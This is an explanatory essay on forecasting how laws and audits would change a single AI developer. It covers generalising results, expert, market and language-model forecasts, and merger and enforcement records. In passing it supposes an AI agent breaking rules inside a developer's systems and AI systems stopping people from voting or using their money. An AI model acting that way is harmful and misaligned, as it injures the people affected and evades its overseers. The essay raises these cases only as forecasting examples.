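Σ means the sum over all groups. Suppose an audit rule raises the share of serious flaws that firms fix before release. In this invented example, the share rises by 15 percentage points at firms whose safety chief can delay a release and by 3 points at the rest. If 75% of the firms in the study have such a chief, the average gain is 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 3, or 12 points. In an industry where only 25% do, the average gain is 6 points.

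No firm in this study gains the average of 12 points. Company D will gain 15 points if its safety chief can delay a release and 3 if the chief cannot. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the chief has this power, the expected gain is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 3, or 7.8 points. Finding out whether the chief has it would improve the forecast more than another study of the average gain would.

The formula works only if the groups capture every difference that changes the effect. If D is under more pressure from rivals to release early than the firms studied, the figure of 15 may be wrong for D even if its safety chief has the right powers. The study must also include firms of D's kind. Pearl and Bareinboim use causal diagrams of each setting to work out which differences researchers can adjust for, and they accept that some differences rule out any transfer. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano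 (2025) propose a statistical method that also identifies settings where existing results don't generalise and researchers should collect more evidence.

### From an average to a new firm

Researchers often know that results differ between firms without knowing which features matter. Suppose studies of the audit rule at many firms find an average improvement of 10 points, with a standard error of 2, and the true effects at individual firms vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8.

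The average effect of 10 is fairly certain, with a standard error of 2 and a 95% interval of about 6 to 14. But a forecast for a new firm also has to include the spread between firms, which has a standard deviation of 8. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 8²), or about 8.2, so the forecast's 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 8.2, or about −6 to 26. The chance of any improvement is about 89%. More studies of the average would barely narrow the forecast, because its interval would still be about −6 to 26 if the standard error fell to zero. These figures assume that the effects are normally distributed and that the new firm is typical of the group.

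Evidence from the company itself can narrow the range. Suppose D has tried the rule, and its own results suggest an improvement of 2 points with a standard error of 6. Partial pooling combines this with the other firms' average, giving each a weight of one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). For D's own evidence that is 1/36, and for the average it is 1/64:

(2/36 + 10/64) ÷ (1/36 + 1/64) ≈ 4.9

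D's own evidence gets 64% of the weight and the other firms' evidence gets 36%. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 4.8, so the chance of any improvement is about 85%. Including the uncertainty in the average across firms, which this calculation leaves out, would raise the prior variance from 64 to 68 and move the estimate only to 4.8.

### How much results vary in practice

The spread in that example may be too small. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) compared studies of 20 kinds of aid programme, such as bed nets and small loans. For the median pairing of a programme and an outcome, other studies' results correctly predicted the sign of a similar study's effect 67% of the time, and the typical error was 2.15 times the average effect. Chance error within studies accounted for only 9% of the variation, so larger studies would not have removed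 most of it. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, gives the corresponding figures in Vivalt's published paper as 61% and 2.49 times. If the typical error for the audit rule were 2.15 times its average effect, the chance of any improvement at a new firm would fall from 89% to about 68%.

Some programmes were much more predictable. Vivalt could get the sign right at least 90% of the time for the effect of bed nets on malaria, of cash payments tied to school attendance on enrolment, and of text-message reminders on attendance. For small loans and financial literacy training, predictions of most outcomes were only slightly better than a coin toss. The predictable programmes seem to require one specific action, so a duty to file a document might carry over between developers better than a duty to exercise better judgement. This is a guess based on a few cases in a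 very different field.

Who runs a programme also matters. According to the abstract of the published version, Vivalt (2020), government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after accounting for study size. Academics ran the Gujarat reform, so a state agency that copied it might see a smaller effect.

Published results can also be too optimistic. *Generalisability* describes a study in which DellaVigna and Linos compared "nudges" (small changes in how officials present a choice) published in academic journals with those in 126 trials by two American government teams. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. A forecaster who has only published studies of a measure should therefore lower their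 average effect before using it.

Knowing more about each project improved Vivalt's predictions, but unevenly. The single most useful feature removed about two-thirds of the variance between studies of deworming's effect on children's weight, but about a fifth for studies of conditional cash payments and enrolment. Even these figures overstate the improvement, because Vivalt chose each feature for how well it fitted the data, and there were only nine deworming studies. Anyone explaining after the fact why audits worked at one developer and failed at another would also be tempted to choose the feature that best fitted the results, and would have even fewer cases.

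### When the rule changes the relationship

Patterns observed under one rule may not hold under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models governments used to predict the effects of economic policies. The models relied on how people had behaved in the past, but people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Cartwright notes that economists of the Chicago School used the argument against government intervention in general.

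Suppose D's staff record 50 near misses a year and D voluntarily shares 40 of them with other developers. A new law then requires D to share every recorded near miss and fines it for late reports. If the fines make staff cautious and they record only 30, D will share 30, fewer than before the law. A legislator who expected 50 shared reports would have assumed that the fines wouldn't change how many near misses staff record.

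Structural modelling is economists' main answer to this problem. The modeller estimates what people want and what limits them, assumes that these stay the same under the new rule, and calculates what people would choose, instead of projecting their past behaviour forward.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tested the approach on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to go without. Todd and Wolpin modelled how parents decide whether to have children and whether to send them to school or work, using only data from families that had not yet received any payments. A child at school gives up the chance to earn a wage, and wages varied, so Todd and Wolpin could estimate how parents responded to the cost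 of schooling without observing any response to a subsidy. They could then model the subsidy as a cut in that cost.

Todd and Wolpin report that the model's predictions closely matched the experiment's results. The test was demanding because the programme was new to the families in the data. It assumed that families in the other villages didn't expect to join later, and Todd and Wolpin found no strong evidence that they did. They also describe earlier tests with mixed results. In one, a structural model was better than a simpler statistical model at predicting how workers at a single firm would respond to a retirement bonus. In another, a structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a competing model but blue-collar employment worse.

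A forecaster could apply the idea crudely to D. Suppose D has accepted a $20 million delay to fix a serious flaw but refused a $60 million one. D apparently values fixing such a flaw at between $20 million and $60 million. A law that adds $1 million in expected fines would then change few decisions, while one that adds $50 million should make D accept any delay costing up to $70 million, and perhaps up to $110 million. The calculation uses D's past choices without assuming that D will repeat them. But it rests on only two decisions, whereas the Mexican surveys covered about 24,000 households. A new chief executive could also change what D wants.

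### What is different about AI developers

How much a rule's effect varies between AI developers is hard to estimate because there are so few of them. If a forecaster measures the effect at five firms and calculates a spread of 8 points, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 23 points, even if each measurement is exact.

Forecasters can add cases from other industries, but then they must allow for differences between industries as well as between firms. AI developers also change so quickly that D's own results may be out of date within a year or two. The table uses invented allowances for each of these problems to show how they would change the earlier estimate of 4.9 points.

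| Change to the example | Weight on D's own evidence | Estimate for D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 4.9 |
| The other firms are in another industry, which adds a spread of 10 points | 82% | 3.4 |
| D's results are old, and the effect may have drifted by about 8 points since | 39% | 6.9 |
| D's results overstate the improvement by 5 points, and the forecaster corrects them | 64% | 1.7 |

The error in the last row is the most dangerous because no weighting can reveal it. A standard error measures only chance variation, so it would be just as small if D had counted its flaws dishonestly or missed some. Under the American crash-reporting order, police and other witnesses could often confirm that a car had hit someone, but when an AI agent breaks a rule inside D's systems, D may hold the only record. A forecaster who can't get an independent check of at least a sample of D's results should give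 them less weight than the formula does, and consider which direction of error D would prefer.

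## Getting probabilities from experts, markets and AI models

Reference classes and a company's own record are rarely enough for a forecast about one developer, so forecasters also have to rely on judgement, usually by asking experts. Behavioural scientists have tested their own judgement by forecasting the results of experiments before seeing them.

### How well experts predict effects

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), 208 academics forecast the results of an online experiment with nearly 10,000 participants. Participants pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Each group had a different incentive, such as a small bonus or a donation to charity. The academics saw the average scores for no bonus and for two rates of pay, then forecast the averages for 15 other incentives.

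In DellaVigna and Pope's study, a typical academic's forecasts were off by 169 points, while the average of all 208 forecasts was off by 93, about 5% of a typical score. Averaging five people's forecasts cut the error to 114, which is almost three-quarters of the gain from averaging all 208. Full professors, highly cited researchers and people who had published on a particular incentive were no more accurate than the rest. A forecaster with a question about company D should therefore ask five reasonably informed people instead of searching for one authority.

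But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and experts tend to share the belief that measures work. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared experts' forecasts in five studies with crude rules. In three of them, the rule was that the treatment would have no effect.

| What the researchers tried | Who predicted | Average prediction | Average result |
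|---|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to get gym members to exercise more | 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | About one extra visit every six weeks |
| 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 more vaccinations per 100 people | 2.1 |
| 14 nudges by American government teams | 237 researchers and practitioners | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |

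The no-effect rule beat the experts in all three studies when Bowen scored the forecasts by squared error. Averaging the experts' forecasts would not have changed this result in the government trials. Their forecasts were too high by 3.37 points on average, so the average forecast had a mean squared error of at least 3.37², or about 11.4, compared with 7.5 for the no-effect rule. A law with fines may well have a larger effect than a reworded letter, so "no effect" is not necessarily the best forecast for D. But it is a good benchmark, and a panel that predicts a large effect should explain why D is an exception.

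Experience with the particular kind of measure seems to reduce the bias. The government forecasts come from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020; published in *Econometrica* in 2022). Participants also predicted the average effect of the government nudges, which was 1.4 percentage points. The median prediction was 5 points among researchers who had never run a field experiment, 3.5 among those who had run at least five, and 1.95 among staff of government nudge teams. For nudges in academic journals, the same staff predicted 3.3 points, but the actual average was 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group generalised from the trials it knew best. They recruited participants through email lists and Twitter, and only 28 worked in nudge teams, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

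For an audit law at D, the equivalent of the nudge-team staff would be people who have audited AI developers and tracked which findings led to changes. Someone who mostly reads published success stories will probably guess too high.

The largest collection of such forecasts, described in *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), shows a similar pattern. It covers 53,298 forecasts on 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite informative about which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

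For a yes-or-no outcome, the forecaster should shrink the measure's estimated effect, not the baseline probability. If a panel gives D a 50% chance of success without a law and 70% with it, halving the effect from 20 percentage points to 10 gives 60% with the law. Halving the 70% instead would give 35%, which would make the law look harmful.

### Conditional trees and the Metaculus workshop

A panel also needs good questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a way of finding them that the Forecasting Research Institute developed. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would raise or lower the probability of a later outcome. The institute tried the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

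1. Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) for their probability of extinction.
2. Each person named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this probability a lot, then gave a new probability for the case where the event happened.
3. Staff turned the events into 75 questions with detailed resolution criteria.
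4. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the team used quick judgements like these to cut the list to about a dozen.
5. The superforecasters and 11 experts then made slower forecasts, at about 20 minutes a question. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.
6. The team ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much the answer should change the forecast, allowing for how likely each answer is.

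The last step can be shown in simplified form for D. Suppose a forecaster gives an evaluation law a 50% chance of success at D. There is a 40% chance that D's safety chief gets the power to delay releases. If that happens, the law's chance of success rises to 80%; otherwise it falls to 30%. The expected size of the change in the forecast is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20, or 24 percentage points. If the question were instead whether D will hire a famous evaluator, and the answer would move the forecast only to 53% or 48%, the expected change would be 2.4 points. The first question deserves ten times as much attention, even if the second gets more news coverage. McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate formula from information theory, but it also gives higher scores to questions whose answers are expected to change the forecast more.

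They compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Superforecasters rated nine of the 13 as more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The most informative 2030 question for both experts and superforecasters was whether AI systems would keep large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money.

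These ratings come from very few people, so one strong opinion could push a question up the ranking. They also measure how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they are right. The first of the questions won't resolve until 2030.

A bigger limitation for policy is that McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal. On average, the experts thought extinction was more likely if AI systems took away people's rights on a large scale. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such an event might also frighten governments into acting and reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another of its studies a similar group had expected less risk after AI disasters that killed many people. An event can raise a forecast of extinction because it is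 a sign of danger, even if it makes people safer. To use a tree for a law at D, a forecaster should draw it twice, with the law imposed and without it, and ask about the same events each time.

Metaculus came closer to forecasting policies directly in a two-day workshop it ran in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers matched about twenty of the most important with possible American policies or agreements between AI companies. Teams of experts and professional forecasters then estimated probabilities for specific questions. On policies for AI hardware, for example, the median probability that more than ten organisations would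 be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% in one case and 68% in the other.

Comparing two cases is the right way to forecast a policy's effect. But the workshop had only about 20 participants, and five or six answered a typical question, so one or two people could account for much of a 17-point gap. Metaculus itself advised against treating the numbers as authoritative. The number of organisations at the forefront is also several steps removed from any harm and doesn't show how one of those organisations would respond.

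### Betting on policies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if D publishes its full test results means that traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to choose policies. Elected representatives would decide how to measure success, and market prices would indicate which policies were likely to achieve it.

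Each policy would need two markets. In the first, trades count only if the policy passes, and traders get their money back if it doesn't. In the second, trades count only if the policy is rejected. If the price is higher in the first market, the government adopts the policy. One advantage for AI policy is that people with private knowledge of a developer have a reason to trade on it, whereas a panel has to know whom to ask.

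The standard objection is that these prices are conditional forecasts, so they mix a policy's effect with the circumstances in which it passes. In the earlier example of a useless law that usually passes after an incident, well-informed traders would set the prices at 78 and 42 cents, and Hanson's rule would recommend passing the law.

One proposed fix is to decide some cases at random. Suppose legislators decided a tenth of such bills by coin toss. If trades on every bill still counted, the prices would move only to about 76 and 44 cents, because ordinary votes would decide the other nine-tenths. But if only trades on the coin-toss bills counted, both prices should be 60 cents, because the toss is unrelated to incidents. Traders would then face a 90% chance of a refund and might not bother to research the bill. The market could make up for this by paying ten times as much on the coin-toss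 bills. Yiling Chen and three other computer scientists worked out payment rules of this kind in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011).

A legislature is unlikely to decide on an AI law by coin toss, but a regulator could make smaller decisions that way, such as which developer gets an unannounced second evaluation this quarter. Even a single coin toss would make the two prices comparable, because traders would know in advance that they could infer nothing about D from the choice. Checking whether the prices were accurate would take many more cases.

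The evidence that markets forecast well comes mostly from simpler questions. DellaVigna and Pope point to markets on whether published experiments would replicate, where prices correlated with the results. Those traders were not predicting the effect of a decision that depended on their own prices. A market on D would also attract few informed traders, and some of them might work there and be able to influence the outcome.

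### Language models as forecasters

AI models can produce a forecast in seconds, along with a convincing explanation. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested whether they could identify the direction of 40 policies' effects, which economists and other social scientists had already measured. The paper classed each finding as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. One counter-intuitive finding was that parents collected their children from daycare later after the centres introduced fines for lateness. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, giving 8,000 answers.

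The models gave the right answer 79.6% of the time, but this figure is flattering. On 14 of the policies they had only to answer yes or no, and they were right 98.7% of the time. The correct answer was "no" for at least 13 of those 14, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored at least 93%. On the other 26, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and their accuracy was 69.3%. The prompt made a huge difference on these harder questions:

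| Prompt | All three-way questions | Counter-intuitive findings only |
|---|---|---|
| List causes and confounders in a set format, then answer | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" (paraphrased) | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| A false claim that analysts agree the policy had no effect | 34.2% | 41.6% |

Across all prompts, accuracy on the three-way questions was about the same for obvious findings (68%) and counter-intuitive ones (69%). But asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings and by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that the models' reasoning only partly overcomes a wrong first intuition. The classification of findings as obvious or counter-intuitive is somewhat unreliable, since three people who checked it agreed only moderately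 often.

The daycare case resembles the question of whether fining D for late incident reports would make it report sooner. The models got it right 39% of the time, even though the study behind it is famous. The last row of the table is even more relevant, because a forecaster who mentions in the prompt that experts expect a law to fail may get that opinion back as a forecast.

The best model, GPT-5.2, got 94% of the three-way questions right, so the average understates what the strongest models can do. But He deliberately chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so the test measures how well models recall and reason about known results. Predicting the effect of an untried law is harder, and a fair test would need policies whose results came out after the model's training ended.

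Models have also become good at forecasting ordinary events. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, told a conference in June that AI may soon be "very close to, or beyond, the best humans". He advises ForecastBench, a project that compares AI and human forecasters. A model with that skill could estimate well how likely D is to meet a reporting deadline under an existing law. But no one can observe whether D would have met the deadline without the law, so a good score on ordinary events is only indirect evidence of how well the model estimates effects.

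*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) cites some more direct evidence, from research in which models sometimes predicted the effects of experimental treatments better than human forecasters did. That is encouraging, but always predicting "no effect" can also beat human forecasters, so a study of AI forecasts of policy should report how they compare with that rule too.

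### Simulating a policy

Barnett and colleagues used models for a different purpose, which was to search through a very large number of policy combinations. For one harm, political manipulation with AI-generated media, members of the public had suggested 31 actions, such as teaching digital literacy in schools. These can be combined in 2³¹ ways, or more than two billion. The method starts with short stories about the harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of policies were in force. Another model, aligned with ratings from the public, scores how severe and widespread the harm is before and after the rewrite. The total score for a set of policies is:

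score = α × (reduction in perceived harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and members of the public rated their support. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. A genetic algorithm then looks for high-scoring sets of policies by repeatedly combining and altering the best sets found so far. It picked a few cheap and popular policies when the weights were equal, and many policies when reducing harm had a heavy weight.

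The score can't show whether a policy works, because the model that rewrites the story also determines what the policy achieves. The harm falls if the model writes a story in which schools teach digital literacy well and pupils remember the lessons. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their results as perceived harm reduction and suggesting the method be used to choose which policies deserve a proper assessment. For D, a similar exercise could help a forecaster think of responses that the panel has overlooked, but it should not supply the probabilities.

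In another kind of simulation, many AI agents play the members of an online community, and researchers run the same situation with and without a new rule. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, argue that believable conversations don't make the results causal evidence, and propose two measures that would state the causal claim precisely. Let p₁ be the chance of an outcome when the cause is present and p₀ the chance when it is absent. If the cause never works in the opposite direction and researchers assign it independently of everything else, then:

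- The probability of necessity is 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁. It is the chance that an outcome which did occur would not have occurred without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency is 1 − (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀). It is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent.

In their invented example, 30% of online discussions turn into severe harassment without a bot that replies to rude messages, and 8% do with it. The cause here is the bot's absence. Its probability of necessity is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or 73%, so most of the discussions that turned into severe harassment without the bot would not have done so with it. Its probability of sufficiency is 1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.92, or 24%, so most of the discussions that avoided severe harassment with the bot would have avoided it anyway.

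The earlier law raises D's chance of holding back a dangerous model from 0.8 to 0.9. Assuming that the law can never backfire, its probability of necessity is the 11% already calculated, and its probability of sufficiency is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 50%, so it would turn half of D's failures into successes. A legislator who thinks D is about to fail should care more about the probability of sufficiency.

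Goyal and colleagues warn that both measures apply only to the simulation unless its rates match real ones. If the bot cut harassment only to 20% in reality, the probability of necessity would fall from 73% to 33%, even if the simulated conversations looked lifelike. They want researchers to check simulations against rules that real communities have tried. A simulation of D's executives would need a similar check, but there are very few past cases to check it against.

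### Combining judgements about one developer

For a question about D, a small panel is the most practical source of a number. Five people are enough if they differ in what they know, for example an evaluator who has worked inside an AI developer, a lawyer who has enforced similar rules, a former employee of D, an auditor from another industry and a superforecaster. They can work through these steps:

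1. Everyone gets the same written policy hypothesis, including the alternative to the measure and the resolution criteria.
2. Working alone, each person estimates the chance of success without the measure. They then estimate it with the measure, imagining that a coin toss had imposed it.
3. Each person writes down the main reasons for the two numbers and one fact that would change them.
4. The panel reads everyone's numbers and reasons, then discusses the largest disagreements.
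5. Each person revises both numbers in private.
6. The organiser averages the revised numbers, shrinks the effect, and keeps every individual forecast so that someone can score it later.

Working alone first matters because averaging works best when people make different mistakes. Suppose five people each make an estimate, and each person's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 20 ÷ √5, or about 9 points. If an early discussion makes their errors correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation is 20 × √(0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5), or about 15 points. Discussion is still useful because one person may know something the others don't, so it comes after the first estimates.

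Here are invented final answers for the evaluation law at D:

| Panel member | Without the law | With the law | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lawyer | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Former employee of D | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Auditor from another industry | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Superforecaster | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The forecasters of government nudges predicted about three times the true effect. Nobody has measured the equivalent bias for AI laws, so the organiser has to judge how much to shrink the predicted effect. Halving it gives 0.10, and a 47% chance of success with the law. The organiser should also publish the uncorrected figures so that readers can apply their own correction.

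The written reasons can matter more than the average. The former employee may expect a small effect because D already fixes most flaws before release, which the lawyer may not know. If the employee can support the claim, the others should raise their baselines and lower their estimates of the effect. If D's practice has changed since the employee left, the employee should revise their estimate instead.

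The organiser can add an AI model to the panel as a sixth member. The organiser should ask it for the two estimates in separate conversations, each time after having it list causes and confounders, and without telling it what anyone else thinks. Running one model many times adds little because its mistakes tend to repeat, so all its answers should count as one opinion. In He's test, a majority vote over ten runs raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%.

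## How predictions about single firms have turned out

Forecasts of how a law will change one AI developer have almost no track record yet. Forecasts in merger control have a much longer one, because competition authorities must routinely predict what particular companies will do, and economists have later checked some of those predictions.

### Predicting prices after a merger

A merger review compares what would happen if two firms combined with what would happen if they stayed apart. American authorities get only 30 days for a first look and, if they demand detailed documents, another 30 days after the documents arrive. Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg (2009), in *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement*, count about 71 of these longer investigations a year over the previous decade.

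Economists often use merger simulations to predict how a merger will affect prices. Suppose an airline carries 1,000 passengers on a route and earns $100 on each. Raising the fare by $10 would drive 100 of them away, so the airline would gain $9,000 from those who stayed and lose $10,000 from those who left. It therefore keeps the old fare. Now suppose 30 of the 100 would switch to a rival that also earns $100 on each passenger. If the airline buys that rival, it recovers $3,000 of the loss, so raising the fare would increase its profit. In a full simulation, economists estimate from past sales how passengers switch between airlines, infer each airline's costs from its current fares, and calculate the most profitable fares under common ownership.

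Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, simulated five airline mergers from the 1980s and compared the predicted fares with those that airlines later charged. The standard simulations were not generally accurate. According to Ashenfelter and colleagues, who count six mergers instead of five, the predicted and actual fare changes differed by 10 percentage points on average. The simulations also ranked the mergers incorrectly by fare increase. Northwest's merger with Republic had the largest predicted increase and the smallest actual one, while Continental's merger with People Express had one of the smallest predicted increases and the largest actual one.

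Peters traces most of the unexplained change to the airlines rather than their passengers, and concludes that the airlines didn't compete as the model assumed. A forecast about D is difficult for the same reason, since it depends on how the company will respond to new circumstances. In a master's thesis, *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry*, Linder (2023) repeated the test on three mergers that followed the 2008 financial crisis and found much the same result.

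Matthew Weinberg and Daniel Hosken tested whether price changes are easier to predict in markets less turbulent than airlines. They studied two American mergers, one between motor oil brands and one between breakfast syrup brands. No important competitor had entered or left either market. The simulations predicted a small price rise for motor oil and, in many versions, a large one for syrup. The motor oil merger did raise prices slightly, but the syrup merger had no effect on them.

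Share prices did no better in a test that Ashenfelter and colleagues describe. A merger that lets an industry raise its prices should also benefit the merging firms' rivals, so the rivals' shares should rise when the merger becomes more likely. The 1979 merger of two microfilm makers, Xidex and Kalvar, led to large price increases, but rivals' shares mostly moved opposite to the prediction, and nearly all the movements were small enough to be due to chance. One explanation is that the affected markets supplied less than 8% of the merging firms' revenue. Alphabet's share price would be a similarly poor guide to how an AI law will affect Google's model testing.

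### Whether merger remedies worked

Authorities can also approve a merger on the condition that the firms sell part of their business to a competitor. This is closer to a governance measure, because the authority is predicting that an order to named companies will preserve competition. The FTC (2017), the American competition and consumer protection agency, reviewed 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. For 50 of them, staff interviewed nearly 200 businesses and collected sales data from almost as many.

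| Type of order | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The buyer got a complete, running business | 100% |
| The buyer got selected assets, such as a factory or a product line | About 70% |
| The buyer had no complaints about the sale process | 78% |
| The buyer had complaints about the sale process | 56% |

The figure for selected assets comes from the commission's full report and covers proposed mergers between competitors. The last two rows are from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer Discusses FTC Merger Remedy Study*. They are harder to interpret, because a buyer whose new business is failing has more reason to complain about how it acquired the business.

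A plausible cause of the gap between the first two rows is that the buyer of a running business gets everything it needs at once, while the buyer of a single product line may have to rely on the seller's computer systems and other support for months. Some buyers needed this help for longer than expected. An outside evaluator who depends on D for access to its logs is in a similar position.

These success rates are probably somewhat too high. The commission was judging its own orders, and Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* points out that the study period ended before two well-known failures, from 2013 and 2015, in which the buyers went bankrupt within a year. Still, about 80% of the orders succeeded. This suggests that an authority can predict an order's effect fairly well if it has decades of experience with similar orders, which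 nobody has with AI developers, and if it approves the buyer in advance and learns from earlier failures.

### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Regulators' cost estimates have a longer record, although they concern whole industries. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted with actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. The total cost was lower than predicted for 14 rules and higher for three.

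The regulators were often right about the cost per unit of pollution removed, but wrong about the total cost because firms removed a different amount than expected. Suppose regulators expect 100 plants to spend $200,000 each to comply with a rule, or $20 million in total. If only 60 comply, and each spends the predicted $200,000, the total is $12 million and the rule removes less pollution than expected. Harrington and colleagues trace these errors to incomplete compliance and to poor estimates of what would have happened without the rule. Unexpected inventions also made some rules cheaper.

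An earlier version of the study, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covers 25 rules and counts a prediction as accurate if it was within 25% of the result. By that standard, regulators overestimated the reduction in pollution or other hazards for nine rules, underestimated it for four, and were accurate for ten. A later review by Resources for the Future, where the three worked, also found more overestimates than underestimates. Of the 22 rules or requirements it covered, regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25% and underestimated those of six, according to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*. Cato generally opposes regulation, but the counts are from Resources for the Future.

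Neither set of rules is a random sample, because researchers could include only rules that someone had gone back to study. Both also make forecasting look easier than it is for a single company. If each of 100 plants has a 60% chance of complying, the number that comply will usually be between 50 and 70, so a forecast of 60 will be close. A single plant with the same 60% chance will either comply fully or not at all.

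### Three orders against named companies

The three orders below are famous because things went wrong at the companies involved, so they can't show how often such orders work. They are useful for comparing what a forecaster could have known on the first day with what happened later.

The Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. The final order, from August 2012, banned further deception about privacy and required a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC as the assessor, and PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that the privacy controls were working effectively. By the end of that period, Facebook had known for over a year that the developer of a quiz app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.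 The public learned the scale of this in March 2018, and Facebook later put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. In July 2019 the commission announced a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, for breaking the 2012 order. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations.

A forecaster in August 2012 had several reasons to doubt that the order would work. Facebook would choose and pay its assessor, and it earned its money from users' data. Commissioner Thomas Rosch had dissented because he worried that the order might not clearly cover what apps on Facebook did with data. The day before the commission made the order final, it had announced a $22.5 million penalty against Google for breaking a similar order less than a year old. These facts would have justified a low probability that 20 years of assessments would prevent serious violations, though none of them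 pointed to Cambridge Analytica in particular. The size of Facebook's later $5 billion penalty was much harder to foresee, since it was more than 200 times what Google had paid.

Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it fixed its governance and risk controls. The Fed lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after concluding that the bank had met the conditions.

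It was easy to predict that the bank would obey the cap, because it publishes its assets every quarter and the Fed has great power over it. The date of the repair was harder to predict. In 2018 the bank's managers, who knew more about it than any outsider, planned to operate under the cap into the first part of 2019, and they were wrong by about six years. In December 2022, nearly five years into the cap, another federal agency ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling loans and accounts, partly over older conduct. The cap also wasn't the only pressure for repair, because the bank was under orders from other regulators and replaced its chief executive in 2019.

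After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, prosecutors accused the company of deceiving the aviation regulator about the flight-control software involved. On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, mostly compensation, and ran a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May 2024 the department told a court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the programme. Boeing disagreed. It accepted a plea deal that July, but a judge rejected it, and in 2025 the department settled for a new agreement without a conviction.

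A forecaster in 2021 could have seen that the agreement was weak because it had no independent monitor and Boeing reported on its own programme. The criminal fine within the $2.5 billion was $243.6 million, about 0.4% of Boeing's 2020 revenue. Seven weeks after the agreement, Boeing also agreed to pay $5.4 million for missing targets in a 2015 settlement with the aviation regulator, a further sign that it might not carry out this kind of programme.

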